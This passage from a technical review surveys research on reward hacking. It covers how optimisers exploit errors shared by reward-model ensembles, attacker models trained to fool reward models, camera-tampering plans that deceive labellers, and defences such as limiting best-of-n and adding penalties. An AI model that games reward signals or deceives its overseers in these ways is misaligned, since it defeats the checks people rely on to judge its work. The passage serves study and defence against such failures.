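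Anchors with independent errors are hard to find. Two language models may share errors with each other and with the ensemble, so Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. They also compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

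### Why the certificate was uninformative

Afrin and Shihab use two anchors to build a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how far a selected output's score can overstate its quality. The designer draws two answers to each prompt and measures the ensemble's error on both against each anchor. For each anchor, subtracting one answer's error from the other's removes any error that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The designer then multiplies the two anchors' differences together. Half the average of these products estimates the variance of the remaining error.

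The guarantee requires a safety margin, because the sample might be unrepresentative. For scores between 0 and 1, the margin added to the variance is

4√(log(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of pairs of answers and δ is the accepted risk that the estimate plus the margin is still too low. The researchers used 80 pairs from school mathematics problems, with an exact check as one anchor, and set δ to 0.025. The margin was 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. As a result, the certificate ruled out no possible error in any of the 855 combinations of ensemble, combining rule and number of candidates.

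The margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of m, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. Even then, the formula would give no useful limit for 32 candidates with these settings, because a small variance can include rare, large errors. With a variance of 0.017, the ensemble could still give a score of 1 to a worthless answer about once in 60 answers. A search through 32 answers would then include at least one such answer about 40 per cent of the time.

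Estimating an average takes far fewer labels than guaranteeing a limit on rare errors. In the same audit, 120 prompts were enough to estimate, to within about 0.03, how much the ensemble reduced overstatement. A designer can similarly label a random sample of selected outputs to estimate the average gap between the outputs' scores and their true quality.

### Which outputs to label

The labelled outputs should come from the system after optimisation. Suppose every member greatly overrates an empty phrase that appears in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary answers. A designer who labels 200 ordinary answers has an 18 per cent chance of seeing the phrase. Best-of-1,000 would find an answer with the phrase for about 63 per cent of prompts, and would probably select that answer. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the outputs, so the designer has to keep taking new samples during training. Gorbett and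 colleagues used fixed claims, and note that errors may be more correlated on text written by the model under oversight.

The labels should also allow comparisons between answers to the same prompt, because best-of-n chooses among those. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved just 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

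Labelling only the outputs on which the members disagree misses every error they all share, although it may well catch most errors. In the test by Kohli, the majority was wrong on 37 per cent of disputed pairs and 9 per cent of unanimous ones. Labelling only the disputed pairs would have missed all 29 unanimous errors. A disagreement penalty makes this problem more serious because it steers the optimiser towards outputs on which the members agree.

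Sampling only disputed cases also makes the members look more independent than they are. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the sample can't include any shared errors, however often the models make them.

The labelled sample therefore has to include outputs on which the members agree. Gorbett and colleagues tested ways to pick out the most suspicious ones. One method took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. In the top 10 per cent of this ranking, 23 per cent of the claims were false, compared with 10 per cent of claims chosen at random. A detector trained on known false agreements ranked false agreements above correct ones 82 per cent of the time on the dataset its training examples came from, but only about 64 per cent of the time on new datasets.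 On the misconceptions, 40 per cent of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 36 per cent of claims chosen at random. A ranking can help a reviewer find some shared errors, but estimating how many there are still requires a random sample.

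## What to do when agreement cannot be trusted

An ensemble whose members share errors can still be useful if the designer adds a safeguard that works even when the members agree. The table matches five options to the three reasons unanimous members can be wrong: they cannot express the true rule, training did not find it, or the labels contradict it. A hack here means a habit that raises an output's score without improving the output.

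| Measure | Failure it can correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit optimisation pressure | None, but it limits the harm from all three | Good outputs that a harder search would have found |
| Penalise unfamiliar outputs | None, but it avoids cases where the data left the rule open | A small extra model, and good outputs that are unusual |
| Label outputs with high, unanimous scores and retrain | Training missed the true rule, or the old labels were worse than the new ones | Labels and retraining |
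| Search for outputs that every member accepts and an anchor rejects | The same, including rarer errors | An extra training run and a reliable anchor |
| Write penalties for hacks as they appear | All three, if someone can describe the hack | A judge that reads every output |

### Limiting the search

Drawing fewer candidates gives an optimiser fewer chances to find a shared error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show exactly how the number matters. Rank all the answers a system might give to a prompt by their scores, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The average true quality of the best of n is then

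V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

The factor n u^(n−1) describes where in the ranking the winner is likely to fall. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent about half the time. Suppose 60 per cent of answers are correct at every rank below the top 1 per cent, but a shared error reduces this to 20 per cent within it. The error lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points if the system gives one random answer, and by 19 points if it gives the highest-ranked of 64.

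An error confined to the very top of the ranking has almost no effect at small n, so good results at n = 32 are weak evidence of good results at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a pool of candidates, estimating V(n) from the labels, and stopping when one more candidate no longer raises it. A designer should never use an n larger than the labelled pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the n at which true quality peaks.

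The researchers tested this on public data from 2024, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average. Three of those reward models did best at n = 1, which means picking an answer at random. One of the three had 340 billion parameters, and using it to pick the best of 32 programs lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

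For each combination, the researchers used half the labelled prompts to choose n and the other half to check the choice. In the six bad combinations, the chosen n was 9.2 points more accurate than n = 32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.9 points. The spread of the scores near the top predicted the failures worse than chance, so a designer could not have used it in place of the labels.

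A softer rule draws a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn. In the study by Gui and colleagues, it did about as well as limiting n. For robots choosing among 75 candidate actions, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

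In reinforcement learning, the drift penalty plays the role of a small n. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, use a standard formula for the system that training would ideally produce. If β is the weight of the penalty, p₀ the original system's probabilities and r the score, two outputs x and y end up with relative probabilities

p(x)/p(y) = [p₀(x)/p₀(y)] × e^((r(x) − r(y))/β).

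If every member overrates an empty phrase by one point, training makes answers with the phrase 2.7 times as common as before, relative to equally good answers without it, when β is 1, and 55 times as common when β is 0.25. This limit on the increase holds however well the members agree. The limit helps little if the phrase was already common, because training then has to change very little to exploit it.

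### When conservative training backfired

Designers sometimes apply similar caution earlier, by keeping a model close to a reference before they optimise it against reward models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made later hacking worse. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A larger β in this method keeps the model closer to its starting point. They made three versions and then optimised each against an ensemble of three reward models, while measuring accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

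Their measure of damage adds up the amounts by which the ensemble's score outran accuracy, after adjusting both for their starting values. It rose with β:

| β in the earlier stage | Damage in the later stage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

This is weak evidence. Three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure counts only the periods when the gap between score and accuracy was positive, and the gap was negative for most of training. In one run it fell to −3 million, which suggests the adjustment divided by a number close to zero. The drift penalty in the later stage also grew with β, so the versions differed in two ways.

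Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves the optimiser little to exploit except the reward models' mistakes. But the variety they measured was almost identical in the three versions. They also state in their proposition that variety falls as β increases, but their proof shows that it rises.

The study therefore gives no good reason to abandon a small n or a drift penalty, but it does give reason not to assume that caution in one stage protects the next. The reference model and the later reward models may have learned from different data, so the reward models may not accurately score outputs that are close to the reference. A designer has to measure true quality after each stage, whatever the value of β.

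### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

A drift penalty discourages all departures from the reference, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider such limits "overly conservative" and instead penalise each answer according to how unfamiliar it is to the reward model.

Their method starts from the list of numbers that a frozen reward model computes for each answer at one of its inner layers. A smaller network learns to predict those numbers, using only ordinary answers. It then predicts well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so its error can serve as a measure of strangeness. The final score is

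reward − λ × (squared prediction error).

The penalty can be calculated with a single reward model, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between models. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels. Scoring an answer with the penalty adds about as much compute as running the reward model itself.

The researchers trained the predictor on answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, gave to GSM8K's training questions. They tested it on GSM8K's test questions, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

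| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, at its best n | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model alone, n = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, n = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed the harm from a large search and beat the reward model alone at its best n. On the other two datasets, the reward model with the penalty did worse at n = 512 than the reward model alone at its best n, so choosing n well would have been the better safeguard. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best there, which shows how poor the reward model was on those questions but not that the penalty corrected it.

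Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. In a second example, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. A simple format check might have achieved some of this.

The method also needs tuning. On GSM8K, it worked best when the penalty had 60 to 80 per cent of the weight, but on the harder datasets the penalty needed all the weight. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse because it also learned to predict the numbers for strange answers. Replacing the reward model's numbers with those of a random network lowered accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0 to 74.9 per cent.

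The penalty can miss shared errors in two ways. It treats a bad habit as familiar if the habit is common in ordinary answers. It also fails if the reward model's inner layers discard the property that separates good answers from bad ones, because the predictor then has no access to that property. Yu and colleagues tested only best-of-n. A system trained by reinforcement learning might also learn to write answers that are easy for the predictor to predict, and the penalty would then shrink as training went on.

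### Labelling what every member likes

When training has settled on the wrong rule, the direct remedy is to label cases that the rule gets wrong. Active learning methods, which choose what to label, usually select other cases. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, selects pairs of answers with nearly equal scores for people to label, because those are the most ambiguous. It would skip a pair in which every hypothesis scores a hack far above a good answer.

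*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes "Beat the Machine", a 2015 game in which players searched for websites that would fool a hate-speech classifier, with the greatest rewards for confident mistakes. According to the same paper, a later method that spread its search widely over confident cases was consistently less useful than labelling the cases where the classifier was least sure. Confident mistakes are rare in ordinary data, so finding them takes many labels. An optimiser makes them common, so searching for them may be a better use of labels.

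The best evidence on labelling an optimiser's outputs comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four training rounds, they took the latest language model's answers to 1,000 instructions, labelled pairs of them, trained a new reward model and optimised against it. Hacking shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels.

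A larger reward model supplied these labels and also judged the results, so the study could not count any of the labels as wrong. The models the researchers trained were small, with at most 410 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues labelled the latest answers in general rather than concentrating on those with the highest scores. Concentrating on answers with high, unanimous scores should reveal shared errors with fewer labels, but their experiment does not test that.

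### Searching for unanimous errors

A designer can also go looking for shared errors before deployment, by training a second system to produce them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did something close to this. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a language model that earned

r₁ − λr₂

for an answer if r₁, the score from the reward model under attack, was above that of a typical answer. The second reward model's score, r₂, counted against the attacker, so the best answers for it were ones that the first model accepted and the second rejected.

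The attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Language models could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before hacking appeared. The main extra work is training both an attacker and a new reward model in each round.

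The formula gives the attacker little reward for an answer that both reward models score highly, so this search finds disagreements and misses shared errors. To find shared errors, a designer could replace r₁ with the lowest score from any member and r₂ with a score from an anchor. The attacker would then search for answers that every member scores highly and the anchor scores low. This is straightforward when the anchor is an exact check, such as tests that a program must pass. If the anchor is a person, each step of the attacker's training would need human judgements. Bukharin and colleagues expect a search of that kind to be expensive and difficult, and note that Amodei and colleagues proposed one in 2016 but did not build it.

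The attacker will also find the anchor's mistakes. If a test program wrongly rejects some correct solutions, the attacker gets as much reward for finding those as for finding real errors. Someone has to check a sample of the answers it finds before they go into the training data as bad examples.

### Penalties written during training

Retraining takes time, and an optimiser may find new hacks in the meantime. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties while the optimiser is running. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward. It can add penalties to a list, one at a time, each written in plain words. A smaller model checks every new answer against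 the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the answer's reward by 0.5. A penalty stays on the list until the sampled answers stop triggering it.

The researchers tried this on counselling conversations and short stories. When they used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on outside tests fell.

| Task and training reward | Best test score | Final test score |
|---|---|---|
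| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The habits were easy to spot once someone looked. Without penalties, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model that wrote the penalties also marked the main counselling test, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage remained when two other models marked it.

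Baldo and colleagues then asked whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that showed a known bad habit and one that did not, and added them to the 30,000 examples in the original training data. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which went from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. When they optimised against the retrained model, the test score again rose and fell, and most of the new hacks differed from the old ones.

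This seems to conflict with the steady improvement that Wolf and colleagues saw. But Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, and their labels depended on the original reward model. The good answer in each pair had to avoid the listed habits and score in the top quarter under that model. The new data therefore corrected the listed errors but otherwise followed the original model's scores. New human judgements might have worked better. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a reward model is safe because it has been trained against every hack found so far.

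Written penalties can correct errors that the labels and the ensemble members share, because they come from outside both. But the method works only after a habit has appeared in several answers, and it misses any habit that the model writing the penalties also rates highly. It works better for faults of style than for plausible factual errors that only an expert would spot.

### When good behaviour is also unfamiliar

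Limits on search and distance can also exclude excellent outputs, which may be as rare as hacks. Under the formula for the drift penalty, an excellent answer that was originally a million times rarer than an ordinary one must score about 14β higher before the two become equally common. In a small test, He and colleagues found that a strong penalty stopped the reward from rising at all, while a weak one made the outputs collapse onto a few types.

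One suggested remedy applies the drift penalty only to the roughly 10 per cent of images that the main reward model ranks much higher than two other reward models do. Because it relies on disagreement between the models, it doesn't penalise errors they share. The other remedy regularly replaces the reference with a recent copy of the system, so that good new behaviour can become the starting point for the next stage.

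Moving the reference is also risky, because if the recent copy has already learned a hack, the penalty will then discourage the system from dropping it. Wolf and colleagues saw a related problem in systems that started each round from a later version, which often failed to recover from early hacking. Starting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the system could improve. A sensible compromise is to move the reference only after people have labelled a sample of the system's current outputs and found them better than before.

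### When the labellers share the error

Three of the five measures rely on people or other anchors to recognise a bad output, but those anchors may miss it. Hurried labellers may prefer copied sentences, as in the summarisation project described earlier, and people who see only camera images will approve a plan that tampers with the cameras. More labels of the same kind would make the members more confident in the same mistake.

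Disagreement among labellers is a different problem. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating language models' answers, even with a shared scoring guide. If their differences are random, averaging several ratings will reduce the resulting error.

When all the labellers make the same mistake, a designer can correct it by giving them something the ensemble lacks, such as more time, the source documents or the result of running a program. If no one can obtain such help, neither new labels nor a search can expose the error. The designer's only options are then to keep optimisation pressure low or not to optimise for that goal.

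### A worked decision

Suppose a company's language model drafts answers to customers' technical questions. Five reward models score the drafts, and the company can afford up to 64 drafts per question. Its engineers can label 2,000 drafts by trying the advice and recording whether it works.

In an earlier labelled sample, the members' errors had an average correlation of 0.55, so the five members are equivalent to 5/3.2, or about 1.56, independent ones. Adding more members of the same kind could never raise this above 1.82. Afrin and Shihab's bound on expected overstatement, in units of one member's typical error, is 2.31 for a search over 64 drafts and 1.33 for a search over four. Making all five members fully independent would lower the bound for 64 drafts to 1.29, so cutting the search to four drafts lowers it nearly as much and requires no extra resources.

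The bound doesn't measure how many good answers a smaller search would lose, so the company needs labels to choose n. For each of 400 questions, it generates 64 drafts in random order and finds the highest-scoring draft among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. The same draft often scores highest in more than one of these groups, so the company needs about 3.25 labels per question to cover the top drafts, or 1,300 in total. The results might look like this.

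| n | Bound on expected overstatement | Selected drafts that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 58% |
| 16 | 1.88 | 60% |
| 64 | 2.31 | 53% |

If the verdicts on two winners differ for 30 per cent of the questions, each comparison between rows is accurate to within about 5 points. The gain from one draft to four and the loss from 16 to 64 are therefore real, but the gain from four to 16 could be chance. Stopping at the first estimated fall would give n = 16. The company should instead use four drafts, because they cost a quarter as much to generate and give fewer chances for error.

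Of the 400 winners at n = 64, 188 did not work, although the ensemble ranked each of them above 63 others. These failures show where the ensemble's members share errors, so the engineers should read the ones that all five members scored highly. If many of them recommend a setting that does not exist, a check against the product's manual can penalise that error. The check will change the winner for some questions, and only those questions will need new labels.

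The company could instead use the 188 failures to retrain the reward models. But the new models would rank the drafts differently, so the table would no longer apply. A new test using the 700 remaining labels would cover about 215 questions, enough to measure each difference to within about 7 points. Given the experience of Baldo and colleagues, the company should not retrain unless it is willing to use the remaining labels for that test. Penalizing unfamiliar drafts would also change which drafts win, so testing a penalty at n = 64 would take up to 400 labels.

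Four drafts already give most of the benefit, so the remaining labels are better used for monitoring. Labelling a hundred randomly chosen answers a month would reveal a collapse in quality, but not a slow decline of a few points. If the success rate falls back towards 50 per cent, the search is no longer helping, and the company should return to a single draft while it finds out why.

Reinforcement learning would need a different stopping rule, because training changes the drafts themselves. The company would keep a drift penalty, save a copy of the model at regular intervals, and label each copy's answers to the same 100 questions. Its 700 labels would be enough for seven copies. It should stop training when two copies in a row fail to improve on the best so far, even if the score from the five reward models is still rising. It should then test the best copy on new questions before deploying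 it.
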